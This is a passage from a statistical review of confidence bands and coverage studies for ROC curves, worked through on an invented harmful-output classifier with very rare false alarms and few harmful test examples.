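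The counts give the two error rates at each boundary between bins. Xu and Tan put simultaneous limits around the cumulative shares at these boundaries, either with the DKW inequality or by giving each share its own exact binomial interval, widened so that all the intervals hold at once. In the binomial method, J bins have J − 1 boundaries, and each tail of each interval gets an error probability of α/(4(J − 1)). These probabilities sum to α over both tails, both classes and all boundaries.

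Suppose the developer of the invented classifier publishes ten bins, and the top bin begins at the operating threshold. The exact intervals at that threshold then run from about 82% to 95% for detection and from about 0.05% to 0.19% for false alarms. They are wider than the intervals for a single threshold, but the false-alarm interval is far narrower than the DKW range of zero to 1.15%. Covering only the nine thresholds between bins allows an exact method, whose intervals narrow when the share is small. An evaluator with all the scores could use the same method by choosing a short list of thresholds before the test.

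The counts don't determine the order of the scores within a bin. Between two neighbouring boundary points, the true curve may rise and then run flat, or run flat and then rise, so it can lie anywhere in the rectangle with those points at opposite corners. If a bin contains a share p of the negatives and a share q of the positives, its rectangle has area pq. The sum of these areas is the width of the interval of possible AUC values, and a larger sample does not shrink it to zero.

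Xu and Tan show the size of this effect in an electrocardiogram database, using age to separate 4,453 patients with a heart attack from 8,318 with normal results. With six age groups, the sample AUC is 0.742 if ties count as half. If the order within groups can vary freely, the AUC can be anything from 0.666 to 0.818, before allowing for sampling error. Xu and Tan can narrow this interval by assuming a limit on how well age distinguishes patients within a group, but the counts do not determine that limit.

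The problem can matter for a safety classifier even when it barely affects the AUC. In the invented top bin, the rectangle is 0.1 percentage points wide and 90 points high, so it adds less than 0.001 to the uncertainty about the AUC. But an operator who can accept at most 0.05% false alarms learns only that the detection rate there is between 0 and 90%, even ignoring sampling error. To build a band for the curve from published bins, the evaluator must therefore add the rectangles to the statistical limits at their corners. Drawing a smooth curve through the points or bootstrapping the counts cannot recover the order of the scores within a bin.

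### The conformal "ROC band"

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Classification Performance* (Zheng, Yang and Song, 2024) uses the name "ROC confidence bands" for bands with a different target. The method uses conformal prediction, which puts an interval around each new case's prediction using labelled calibration data. Here the interval is for the true probability that the case is positive given its features. At each threshold, the method counts the cases whose intervals have lower ends above the threshold, and separately those whose intervals have upper ends above it. The counts among positive cases give limits for the detection rate, and those among negative cases give limits for the false-alarm rate.

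These limits are for the "oracle" curve of the particular test set, the curve obtained by ranking its cases by their true probabilities. They are not for the classifier's own true curve in the population. The main theorem shows that the limits contain the oracle curve at one randomly chosen jump with a probability that approaches the stated level as the training and calibration sets grow. It does not guarantee that the whole curve lies inside the limits, so the band is not simultaneous in the sense of the other constructions.

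A conformal band can remain wide even with millions of test cases if the classifier's probabilities are poor, because its width reflects how far the classifier is from an ideal one. A DKW band for the same classifier would shrink almost to a line, because the evaluator would know the classifier's error rates precisely, even if those rates were high.

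## How often do these bands contain the true curve?

A real classifier's true ROC curve is unknown, so statisticians test bands by simulation. They choose the score distributions for harmful and harmless outputs, which determine the true curve. Then they repeatedly draw a test set, build a band, and check whether it contains the whole curve. The share of bands that contain the whole curve is an estimate of the method's coverage, accurate to within about one percentage point for a 95% band and 2,000 repetitions.

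### The true curve and the next sample's curve

Macskassy and colleagues drew scores from two normal distributions, with a standard deviation of 3.75 for positives and 3 for negatives. They moved the means apart in seven steps, so the area under the curve ran from 0.62 to 0.98. Each example had an even chance of being positive, and the test sets held between 25 and 25,000 examples. The bands had a stated, or nominal, confidence of 90%.

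For each band, the team drew 1,000 fresh test sets of the same size and counted how many of their ROC curves fell entirely inside the band. A band is less likely to contain one of these curves than the true curve. For example, at a single point, a 90% interval for the true rate contains the estimate from a second test set of equal size about 76% of the time.

Campbell's fixed-width bootstrap band contained the true curve in about 90% of cases but was too narrow for fresh curves. The bootstrap estimated the spread of the curves well, but it centred the band on one sample's curve, which was itself some way off. When the team drew the resamples from the population instead of from one test set, the bands contained 89% of fresh curves. The team also tried doubling the width of a 68.4% band. With 1,000 examples or more, this overshot the 90% target, containing 94 to 99% of fresh curves in all but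 one setting.

The curve that a band should cover depends on who is using it. An operator who screens millions of outputs will see error rates very close to the true ones, and so needs a band for the true curve. An auditor who plans to repeat the evaluation on 200 new harmful outputs should expect the new curve to leave that band fairly often, even if the classifier has not changed.

The Kolmogorov and binormal bands were both too wide even for fresh curves, and the true curve needs a narrower band still. The Kolmogorov band's extra width is expected because it allows for the worst case. The binormal band's extra width is odd because the scores really were normal, and Macskassy and colleagues don't explain it. A band that is too wide still contains the curve at least as often as stated, but it shows less precisely where the curve lies.

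The study built only ten bands in each setting, or 700 across seven separations and ten sample sizes. If the overall figure of about 90% of bands containing the true curve comes from the same runs, 700 bands are enough to support it. They are far too few to show whether the fixed-width band fails at one particular sample size.

### Why more data made a wrong model worse

Macskassy and colleagues also tried a parametric bootstrap, which fits a distribution to each class's scores, uses the fitted distributions to estimate the curve, and draws the resamples from them. When the scores were normally distributed, its bands contained between 66% and 94% of fresh curves, which was closer to the target than the other methods came.

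They then used Covertype, a public data set for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. They trained five kinds of classifier on 100 examples and scored the remaining roughly 490,000, a population large enough to treat as the truth. They fitted each class with an asymmetric normal distribution, a bell curve with different widths on its two sides. The share of fresh curves inside the nominal 90% bands was as follows.

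| Examples in test set | Decision tree | Logistic model tree | Naive Bayes tree | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.2% | 69.3% | 74.3% | 73.9% | 88.3% |
| 250 | 12.1% | 86.2% | 84.8% | 61.3% | 64.0% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 79.1% | 48.7% | 34.0% | 51.1% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 72.7% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 25,000 | 0% | 42.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The real scores had several peaks, so a bell curve, which has only one, could not fit them well. The fitted ROC curve therefore missed bumps in the true one, and more data could not fix this. The band's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a band that reaches 20 points either side of the curve at 25 examples reaches only about 0.6 points at 25,000. If the fitted curve is 3 points off somewhere, the wider band can still contain the true curve, but the narrower one almost never will. The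 decision tree fared worst, perhaps because it gives every example in the same leaf the same score, so its scores are far from a smooth bell curve.

Macskassy and Provost's *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves* (2004), an earlier study on the same data, found a similar sharp drop in the binormal band's coverage. With a decision tree, the nominal 95% band contained 92% of fresh curves at 12,500 examples but only 35% at 25,000. The 2005 study, which trained other classifiers on fewer examples, found the binormal band too wide on Covertype, so its behaviour on real scores is hard to predict.

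The fixed-width band did better in the 2004 study. It contained 47% of fresh curves at 625 examples, 82% at 1,250 and about 96% from 12,500 upwards. But Macskassy and Provost set its width from 1,000 test sets drawn from a pool of 125,000 examples, whereas an evaluator has only one test set to resample. Intervals computed separately at each false-alarm rate and then joined contained only 30 to 43% of fresh curves.

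### Three methods on small samples

Martínez-Camblor and colleagues tested how often three nominal 95% bands contain the true curve over the whole range of false-alarm rates: their own smoothed bootstrap, the simulated large-sample limit of Jensen, Müller and Schäfer, and Demidenko's version of the binormal band. They ran 2,000 simulations in each of 48 settings, which combined twelve pairs of score distributions with four sample sizes. The samples had 50 or 100 positives, with either as many negatives or twice as many.

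The table gives results for 100 positives and 200 negatives. The number in brackets is the band's average height, measured as the area between its limits, so 0.32 means that the band spans 32 percentage points of detection rate on average.

| Scores | Smoothed bootstrap | Simulated limit | Binormal band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes normal, equal spread | 99.6% (0.32) | 46.7% (0.26) | 59.8% (0.10) |
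| Both normal, positives three times as spread out | 98.4% (0.27) | 96.1% (0.33) | 93.9% (0.15) |
| Normal negatives, 15% of positives score like negatives | 94.4% (0.16) | 43.4% (0.14) | 0.5% (0.06) |
| Log-normal negatives, normal positives | 98.7% (0.24) | 0.7% (0.12) | 0.0% (0.09) |
| Both gamma (first of four pairs) | 99.5% (0.28) | 88.1% (0.23) | 0.0% (0.11) |

Of the 48 settings, the smoothed bootstrap reached 95% coverage in 32, the simulated limit in 9, and the binormal band in none. With log-normal negatives, which have a long upper tail, the binormal band did not contain the true curve in any simulation. With gamma scores, which are also skewed, it contained the curve in at most 5.1% of simulations. The binormal bands were also the narrowest in most settings, so a reader who chose a method by its apparent precision would have picked the one with the worst coverage.

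The third row most resembles a safety problem. A classifier that cannot recognise some kind of harm will score those outputs like harmless ones, so the harmful class's scores become a mixture. Even the smoothed bootstrap's coverage stayed below 95% at all four sample sizes in this row, ranging from 88 to 94%. Its lowest coverage in any setting was 80.5%, with 50 examples in each class, log-normal negatives and widely spread positives. Doubling the smoothing in that setting lowered coverage to 70.8%.

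The theory behind the simulated limit does not cover the ends of the curve. Martínez-Camblor and colleagues found that the ends caused most of the failures, especially where the curve is steep. A band that left out the ends might have done much better, but an operator who needs very few false alarms works at one of them. The smoothed bootstrap also had trouble at the ends, and its inventors had to truncate its limits there to get suitable coverage.

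The two studies disagree about the binormal band when its assumption holds. Macskassy and colleagues found it far too wide, but Martínez-Camblor and colleagues found that it covered the true curve only 60% of the time when both classes were exactly normal (first row of the table). The studies used different versions of the band, and Martínez-Camblor and colleagues say they programmed the rival methods from their own reading of the original papers, so differences in implementation could explain the disagreement. Whatever the cause, knowing that the scores are normal would not be enough to trust software that computes this band.

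Even the successful bands were also tall, with average heights typically between 20 and 40 points. In a real data set with 45 infections among 836 surgical patients, where glucose level was the score, the smoothed bootstrap band had an average height of 48 points and included the diagonal, which is the curve of a useless test. Joining pointwise intervals from three common software packages gave a narrower band, at 26 points, but in the simulations such bands covered the true curve at most 78.9% of the time, and almost never for four of the twelve pairs of distributions. Such bands are still used. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of resampled curves at each false-alarm rate, though it labels the result pointwise.

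### Later coverage studies

*Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) supports the earlier lesson about wrong models. It evaluates methods that choose a scale on which one class's scores are a shifted copy of the other's, then describe the gap between the classes by a single number. The simulations used nominal 90% bands and 25, 50 or 100 examples in each class, with 10,000 runs per setting. Except for tests that could not separate the classes at all, only models with the correct scale gave accurate bands.

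Its intervals for the area under the curve repeat the Covertype pattern on a small scale. With normal scores and a true area of 0.95, the intervals from one wrong model had 56% coverage at 25 examples per class, 36% at 50 and 12% at 100. Another model, based on the logistic distribution, gave intervals for the area with coverage near 90% even when the model was wrong, but its bands were accurate only when it was right. A model can therefore be good enough for the area and still misplace the curve, so an evaluator should not take accurate intervals for the area as evidence that the band is accurate.

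*Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves and Confidence Bands for Support Vector Machines* (2018) reports more encouraging results. Its bootstrap band, with a nominal level of 90%, contained the true curve about 90% of the time. But with only 100 repetitions per setting, that result is compatible with true coverage of about 84 to 96%. The study checked coverage only at false-alarm rates between 1% and 99%.

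Li and Yu used larger samples, with 1,000 to 10,000 people in simulated experiments and 2,000 random assignments to treatment. Their simultaneous bands had at least the nominal 95% coverage, but covered only the range from 5% to 95% on the horizontal axis. Below 5%, Li and Yu tested intervals for one point at a time. In their most extreme case, at a rate of 0.4%, about 20 control outcomes were above the threshold, which is also the number of harmless outputs that the invented classifier flags. There, the interval designed for the tail contained the true value of 0.9% in 99.6% of trials and was 1.2 percentage points wide on average. The coverage of an interval based on estimated densities fell as low as 85%, at a rate of 1.5%.

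These results are only partly reassuring for a classifier. Li and Yu's intervals are deliberately conservative. Nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, so the formula leaves out a term that would narrow the intervals. Li and Yu's curve also lies near the diagonal, while a good classifier's curve can be many times steeper at such low rates.

Positives are also rare in drug discovery, where chemists rank compounds and test those at the top. Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022), in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, study a data set in which 2.65% of compounds are active, and they consider testing as little as 0.1% of the compounds. Their curve plots the detection rate against the share of all compounds tested. In simulations with normal and with beta-distributed scores, the preprint, *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug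 Discovery* (2019), found that an adjusted version of the studentised band best balanced coverage and width. Beta distributions run from 0 to 1 and can be concentrated near either end, so this study is the closest match to safety scores among these studies.

The horizontal axis here, though, is the fraction of compounds tested rather than the false-alarm rate. At 2.65% prevalence, a method with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would select about 2.5% of the compounds. Testing only the top 0.1% may involve almost no false alarms, so good coverage at that fraction does not imply good coverage for an ROC curve at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

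Studies of single-number metrics give some idea of how class imbalance affects coverage. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), 10% of cases were positive, and ordinary bootstrap intervals for F1 with a nominal level of 95% rarely reached even 90% coverage in samples of 30 to 100, which contain only three to ten positives on average. Adding a small artificial count before resampling raised the coverage. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) identified the worst failures of bootstrap intervals on test sets of 50 images. All the failures for accuracy came from imbalanced data, as did 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates of the two classes.

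Coverage can also be higher than stated. In face matching, *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) found this for Wilson intervals, a standard formula for proportions, when estimating the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. At low miss rates, bootstraps that smoothed the scores with a log-normal model did better than those that did not, so assuming a distribution for the scores can help when the assumption is roughly right.

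### How far these tests are from a safety classifier

The invented test set has a hundred harmless outputs for every harmful one, but the two main simulation studies used roughly equal classes or at most two negatives per positive. With 200 negatives, the smallest observable nonzero false-alarm rate is 0.5%. None of the studies above tests a simultaneous ROC band with a class imbalance close to that of the invented test set, or reports the band's coverage separately for false-alarm rates below 1%.

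A band for the whole curve must contain the curve's left edge, so the largest simulations of Macskassy and colleagues did, in a sense, test very low false positive rates. But a fixed-width band may contain the left edge easily because it is far too wide there, and a coverage figure for the whole curve would not show this.

These studies also leave a gap in the evidence on scores that pile up near 0 and 1. The pile-up does not harm the Kolmogorov and fixed-width bands, but methods that work on the raw scale are more vulnerable to it. Suppose 90% of the 200 harmful outputs score 0.999 and the rest score close to 0. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the smoothed bootstrap adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.10. With a threshold of 0.95, that noise pushes almost a third of the high scores below the threshold, and the detection rate in the resamples drops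 from 90% to about 61%. Converting the scores to log-odds first would spread them out, but these studies do not show which scale gives better coverage.

An evaluator can run a rough check on the classifier's own scores, much as Macskassy and colleagues did with Covertype. The evaluator treats the full test set as the population, draws many smaller test sets from it, say with 50 harmful and 5,000 harmless outputs, and counts how often the band built from each one contains the full set's curve. A low count would be a good reason to reject the method, but a high count is weaker evidence in its favor, because a band built on a wrong model can pass at 50 harmful outputs and fail at 200.

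## What happens when harmful outputs are few and false alarms must be very rare?

Dividing Hsieh and Turnbull's large-sample variance by the number of harmful outputs gives the variance of an estimated detection rate:

Var R̂(t) ≈ R(t){1 − R(t)}/n_pos + r(t)² · t(1 − t)/n_neg.

The first term comes from the harmful outputs and the second from the harmless ones, which place the threshold.

Suppose that both classes of scores in the invented test set are normal with equal spread, and that the true detection rate is 90% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The ROC curve's slope at that point is about 52, so an error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-alarm rate changes the detection rate by about half a point. The 200 harmful outputs contribute a standard error of 2.1 points, and the 20,000 harmless ones contribute 1.2 points. Variances add, so the combined standard error is 2.4 points and the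 95% margin of error is 4.7 points.

The harmful outputs account for about three quarters of that variance. Doubling them to 400 would reduce the margin to 3.7 points, while even an unlimited number of harmless outputs would reduce it only to 4.2. The harmless outputs account for a larger share of the variance near the left edge of the curve, where the slope rises quickly.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless outputs flagged | Detection rate | Slope | Standard error from harmful outputs | Standard error from harmless outputs |
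|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 98.0% | 1.8 | 1.0 points | 0.1 points |
| 0.1% | 20 | 90.0% | 52 | 2.1 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.03% | 6 | 82.6% | 232 | 2.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 0.01% | 2 | 74.3% | 814 | 3.1 points | 5.8 points |

Below a false-alarm rate of about 0.034%, where only seven harmless outputs score above the threshold, the harmless outputs contribute more error than the harmful ones. At a rate of 0.1%, they would do so if there were fewer than about 6,000 harmless outputs or more than about 660 harmful ones, or if the curve's slope were above 95. The bottom row of the table is only a rough guide because it has just two harmless outputs above the threshold. The standard error of the false-alarm rate is then 70% of the rate itself, and the curve bends too much over that distance for a single slope to describe it.

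Only harmless outputs can improve the estimate of the false-alarm rate at a given threshold. With twenty false alarms, the standard error of that estimate is 22% of its value, compared with 2.4% for the detection rate. An operator who worries about reviewers' workload therefore needs more harmless outputs, while one who worries about missed harm at a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs more harmful outputs, which are harder to collect.

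### Why the DKW band fails at the left edge

For the invented test set, the DKW band allows for an error of 10.5 percentage points in the detection rate and 1.05 percentage points in the false alarm rate. The second error is larger than the 0.1% false alarm rate at the operating point, so the band's lower limit on detection there is zero. The upper limit is 100%, so the band rules out no detection rate, even though the classifier caught 180 of the 200 harmful outputs.

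The lower limit can rise above zero only when the horizontal allowance is below 0.1 percentage points, which requires more than about 2.2 million harmless outputs. An allowance of 0.05 points requires ln(80)/(2 × 0.0005²), or about 8.8 million. The lower limit would then be only about 75%, because the curve is at 86% at a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and the evaluator must subtract 10.5 points to allow for the small number of harmful outputs.

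The problem arises because the allowance is the same size for every share. With 20,000 outputs, it is 1.05 percentage points, which is about three standard errors for a share near one half but about 47 for a share near 0.1%. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* uses a one-sided version of the inequality, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ). For an evaluator who needs only a lower limit on detection, this reduces the allowance to 0.96 points, which is still far too large for a share near 0.1%.

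### Restricting the range

A band that covers only low false-alarm rates doesn't have to allow for the large errors in the middle of the distribution. Near zero, the Brownian bridge that describes the sampling error behaves like a random walk, and its largest excursion between 0 and u grows in proportion to √u. A fixed allowance that holds over this range with 97.5% confidence is about 2.5√(u/n_neg). For false-alarm rates up to 1%, the allowance is 0.18 percentage points instead of 1.05, but the band's lower limit at a 0.1% false-alarm rate is still zero. For rates up to 0.2%, the allowance is about 0.08 points, and the lower limit rises to about 70%. However, the band gives no information about thresholds with higher false-alarm rates than the range it covers.

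Studentised bands gain less from restricting the range of false-alarm rates, because their width already follows the standard error. Suppose the evaluator wants limits at 20 false-alarm rates from 0.05% to 1%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error probability equally among the 20 intervals, so the chance that any of them misses the true value is at most 5%. Each interval then extends 3.02 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, and the margin at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% grows from 4.7 points to 7.3. With 100 false-alarm rates, it would be 8.4 points. Simulating the errors jointly gives intervals that extend fewer standard errors, because errors at neighbouring rates are correlated. However, restricting the range cannot reduce the margin below the 4.7 points of a single interval.

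Hsu and Lieli also give a one-sided band, which uses the largest standardised error in one direction only. With the Bonferroni correction for 20 rates, a lower limit alone is 2.81 standard errors, or 6.8 points, below the estimate. A lower limit is enough for an operator who only needs assurance that the classifier catches enough harm.

All of these margins treat the slope as known, but the evaluator must estimate it in a region that holds only 20 harmless outputs. Li and Yu's method has an advantage when scores pile up near 0 and 1, because with their rank-based estimate of the slope, the whole band depends only on the order of the scores, so the choice of scale cannot distort it.

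### Bands that tighten in the tails

A better allowance for the harmless outputs would be narrow where false alarms are rare and wide elsewhere. Berk and Jones proposed a test in 1979 that leads to such a band, and Owen worked out the band in 1995. It measures the gap between an observed share s and a possible true share u by

K(s, u) = s ln(s/u) + (1 − s) ln{(1 − s)/(1 − u)},

and it keeps every u for which n·K(s, u) is at most a critical value κ. For small gaps, this amounts to allowing √(2κ) standard errors at every threshold.

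Dümbgen and Wellner (2014), in *Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, simulated a critical value of 5.66 for 500 observations and 95% confidence. The critical value grows slowly with the sample size, roughly as log log n. Extrapolating to 20,000 harmless outputs and 97.5% confidence gives a value of about 7, which corresponds to about 3.7 standard errors. An observed false-alarm rate of 0.1% is then compatible with true rates from about 0.04% to 0.21%, compared with zero to 1.15% under the DKW band.

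The band for the ROC curve follows from the same argument as for DKW. If the true false-alarm rate at a threshold is 0.1%, the observed rate lies between 0.03% and 0.19%, where the estimated detection rates are 82.6% and 93.0%. Allowing for sampling error in the harmful outputs, with a critical value of about 6.3, widens these limits to about 72% and 98%. Almost all the improvement over DKW comes from the harmless outputs. Subtracting DKW's 10.5 points from 82.6% also gives a lower limit of about 72%, so an evaluator could use Berk–Jones for the harmless outputs and the simpler DKW inequality for the harmful ones.

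The Berk–Jones band is wider than DKW in the middle of a distribution. Dümbgen and Wellner designed a new band to remove that disadvantage by letting the critical value rise towards the ends and fall in the centre. In their published values for 500 observations, the margin around a share of one half is 6.0 points for Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 7.5 for Berk–Jones and 6.6 for the new band. When no observation lies beyond the threshold, the upper limits are 6.0%, 1.1% and 2.2% respectively. In theory the new band matches Berk–Jones in the tails as samples grow, but Dümbgen and Wellner admit that this "requires huge sample sizes to materialize". At up to 10,000 observations, it was 1.5 to 2 times as wide as Berk–Jones in the extreme tail. Berk–Jones is therefore the better choice for an operator who needs very few false alarms, although *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) correctly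 describes the newer band as having the optimal rate.

Direct comparisons support using either in place of DKW at the edge. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026) used both DKW and Berk–Jones bands to choose model settings by the performance each setting can guarantee except with a small probability. Berk–Jones gave stronger guarantees for most probabilities, especially in the tails. *Application of Equal Local Levels to Improve Q-Q Plot Testing Bands* (2021) describes a closely related method, equal local levels. It tests each ranked observation separately at one common level, chosen so that the whole set of tests has the stated error rate. When the threshold is set at a given rank among the harmless scores, the true false-alarm rate has an exactly known beta distribution, so the method needs no approximation at the edge.

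Tail-adapted bounds can also be too cautious to be useful. *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (Shi, Wang and Ma, 2026) gives a simultaneous band for the ROC curve with the miss rate in place of the detection rate. The band's margin adapts to the observed rate and is computed from an explicit formula rather than by simulation. For thresholds on a single score, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.63% on the invented classifier's false-alarm rate, which is lower than DKW's limit but three times the Berk–Jones limit. For the 200 harmful outputs, its lower limit on the detection rate is only about 49%, compared with about 80% from DKW.

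Shi and colleagues also derive how large a gap between two curves must be before a test can reliably detect it, and they prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better. When the false alarm rate is near zero, the size of this gap depends on how steeply the curve rises. In one of their families of curves, the detectable gap at the left edge shrinks only as n^(−1/ρ), where n is the number of observations and ρ can be any number from 1 upwards. With ρ = 4, halving the gap takes 16 times as many observations. A better band can therefore avoid the unnecessary width of the DKW band, but it cannot make a very steep left edge easy to estimate.

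### Exact intervals on a short grid

Most operators would seriously consider only a few thresholds, so they can also use the exact binomial method that Xu and Tan apply to bins. If 85% is a valid lower limit for the detection rate at one threshold, it is also valid at every lower threshold. Xu and Tan therefore replace each lower limit with the highest one found at that threshold or any higher one, and each upper limit with the lowest one found at that threshold or any lower one.

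At four thresholds, the invented classifier flags 6, 20, 60 and 200 harmless outputs, and 165, 180, 190 and 196 harmful ones. Dividing the total error probability of 0.05 equally among four thresholds, two classes and two tails gives each confidence limit an error probability of 0.05/16. At the threshold with 20 false alarms, the intervals run from 83% to 95% for the detection rate and from 0.05% to 0.18% for the false alarm rate.

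The ROC curve never falls as the false-alarm rate rises, so the limits at nearby thresholds also bound the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.1%. The threshold with six false alarms has a true false-alarm rate of at most 0.082% and a detection rate of at least 74%, so the detection rate at 0.1% is also at least 74%. The threshold with 60 false alarms has a true false-alarm rate of at least 0.2%, so its upper limit of 98% also applies at 0.1%. Using a grid threshold with eight false alarms instead of six would raise the lower limit slightly, to about 76%.

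The evaluator must fix the thresholds without looking at the test scores, but can fix them by rank, deciding in advance how many harmless outputs will score above each one. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* notes that the usual exact upper limit for the false-alarm rate still holds when thresholds are set this way. The harmful scores form an independent sample, so their intervals remain valid too.

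These are the 95% limits for the invented classifier's detection rate at 0.1% false alarms, if its estimated curve follows the normal-score curve:

| Method | Coverage | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-sample interval | This false-alarm rate only | 85% | 95% |
| Large-sample intervals with Bonferroni correction | 20 rates from 0.05% to 1% | 83% | 97% |
| Exact intervals on a grid | Curve, from four thresholds | 74% | 98% |
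| Berk–Jones band | Whole curve | 72% | 98% |
| DKW band | Whole curve | 0% | 100% |

The large-sample limits look much better than the exact ones, partly because they rely on a normal approximation and a known slope. The exact methods also assume the worst combination of errors in the two classes, whereas the large-sample formula adds their variances. With 20 false alarms, the achievable width is probably between the large-sample and exact results, but only the Berk–Jones, grid and DKW limits have a guarantee that doesn't require a large sample.

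Xu and Tan's simulations give some idea of the grid's advantage, although their target was the area under the curve. In a design with sparse counts and four bins, the average interval was 0.392 wide with exact binomial limits and 0.443 wide with DKW. Both methods were conservative. The binomial bands covered their target in at least 99.5% of repetitions in every design, and the DKW bands covered it in every repetition.

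### Tests in drug screening and privacy auditing

The nearest test with realistic imbalance comes from drug screening. Ash and Hughes-Oliver simulated collections of 150,000 compounds, of which about 300 (0.2%) were active. They computed bands for the hit-enrichment curve, which plots detection against the share of compounds tested, at 25 points ranging from 2 compounds tested to 15,000. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times for each of five pairs of score distributions.

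Ash and Hughes-Oliver compared the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the standard error by 3.09 for 25 points, with a studentised band, which uses a smaller multiplier. They also tried each with an old adjustment for small counts, which adds two successes and two failures before computing a proportion. If a chemist tests two compounds from a collection containing 300 active ones and neither is active, the plain estimate of the detection rate and its standard error are both zero. The adjusted estimate is 2/304, and its standard error is above zero. The adjusted Bonferroni bands had the highest coverage but were the widest. The adjusted studentised bands were narrower and still had what Ash and Hughes-Oliver call "excellent coverage".

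This is encouraging for large-sample bands at extreme imbalance, if the evaluator corrects for small counts. Their variance formula has the same two parts as the ROC formula, but it fixes the share of all outputs flagged instead of the false-alarm rate. For the invented test set with 1% of outputs flagged, it gives a standard error of 2.7 points, close to the 2.4 points for the ROC curve.

Their real example also shows how to compare two classifiers more precisely when positives are scarce. With 85 active compounds and 10% of the collection tested, a combined score found 5.9 percentage points more of the active compounds than the best single method did. The standard error of this difference was 6.1 points when the two scores were treated as independent, but 2.5 points after accounting for both having ranked the same compounds. When only 0.1% of the collection was tested, or three compounds,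 no statistical method could distinguish the two scores.

Exact methods face a similar difficulty in privacy auditing. An auditor trains a model many times with and without a certain record, and an attack scores each trained model for signs of that record. The attack's false-alarm and miss rates at a threshold give a lower limit on how much the model leaks, and the strongest evidence often comes from very low false-alarm rates. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* compared ways to compute that limit in 10,000 simulated audits for each of twelve settings. With 2,000 scores per class, the DKW limits at the lowest false-alarm rates were worse than the error rates of random guessing.

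When auditors tried many thresholds and reported the best result without correction, the nominal 95% limit exceeded the truth in up to 19.4% of audits. More data made this worse. Every valid method erred far in the other direction:

| Method | Highest share of wrong limits (5% allowed) |
|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | 0.29% |
| Exact intervals with Bonferroni correction | 0.00% |
| DKW | 0.07% |
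| Threshold chosen on separate data | 0.42% |
| Five-fold selection | 0.11% |

In five-fold selection, the auditor chooses a threshold on one fifth of the scores, computes the limit on the rest, repeats this for each fifth, and reports the best of the five limits after a Bonferroni correction. Even a threshold fixed in advance gave a wrong limit in fewer than 0.3% of audits, because the calculation combines pessimistic limits for false alarms and for misses, and both are seldom needed at once. Any figure for precision that pairs the worst ends of two intervals is conservative for the same reason.

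No valid method was always best on real models. In one published audit of a model with a claimed leakage limit of 4, the uncorrected method gave an average lower bound of 3.11 on the leakage, compared with 1.84 for DKW and 1.43 for five-fold selection. DKW is therefore a poor choice at the edge of the curve but can be the best valid method when the useful thresholds lie further in.

### When a count is zero

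If none of n harmless outputs scores above a threshold, the estimated false-alarm rate and its estimated standard error are both zero. The bootstrap does not help, because every resample also contains no false alarms. In a case of this kind that Xu and Tan simulated, a large-sample test with a nominal error rate of 2.5% wrongly rejected the null hypothesis in 11.3% of repetitions, and its estimated standard error was zero in every one of them.

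If the true false-alarm rate is A, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n harmless outputs is (1 − A)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the exact 95% upper confidence limit, A = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. With no false alarms among 20,000 harmless outputs, the limit is 0.015%. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, an evaluator needs about 30,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms, and about 300,000 to show that it is below 0.001%. One false alarm raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

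In the running example, 1 output in 10,000 (0.01%) is harmful, which is lower than the 0.015% limit on the false-alarm rate. If the classifier catches 70% of harmful outputs at that threshold and its false-alarm rate is 0.015%, its precision would be about 32%, even though every flag in the test set was correct.

Misses follow the same rule. If the classifier catches all 200 harmful outputs, its miss rate could still be 1.5%. If only ten of them belong to some category of harm and it catches all ten, the exact limit on the miss rate for that category is 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, since the approximation is poor for such small samples.)

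A simultaneous band needs a higher limit because it covers every threshold. With a critical value of 7, the Berk–Jones limit for zero false alarms among n harmless outputs is 7/n, or 0.035% when n is 20,000. Dümbgen and Wellner adapt a 1956 argument by Bahadur and Savage to show that no band can have a much lower limit without assuming something about the distribution. For any 95% band that makes no such assumption, the limit at the far end falls below c/n with a probability of at most about 5% × eᶜ. With c = 1 and 20,000 harmless outputs, the limit therefore falls below 0.005% in at most about 14% of samples.

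### Precision–recall curves

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall (the detection rate) as the threshold varies. The points in the following table all lie in the leftmost 1% of an ordinary ROC plot, where a reader could hardly tell them apart.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision in the test set | Precision in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 49% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 90.0% | 90% | 8% |
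| 0.03% | 82.6% | 96% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 74.3% | 99% | 43% |

The operator can raise the share of correct flags in traffic from 1 in 100 to more than 4 in 10 by accepting a detection rate about 24 points lower. This tradeoff appears on a precision–recall curve but not in the area under the ROC curve, which under the normal model is 0.999 for this classifier whichever threshold the operator picks.

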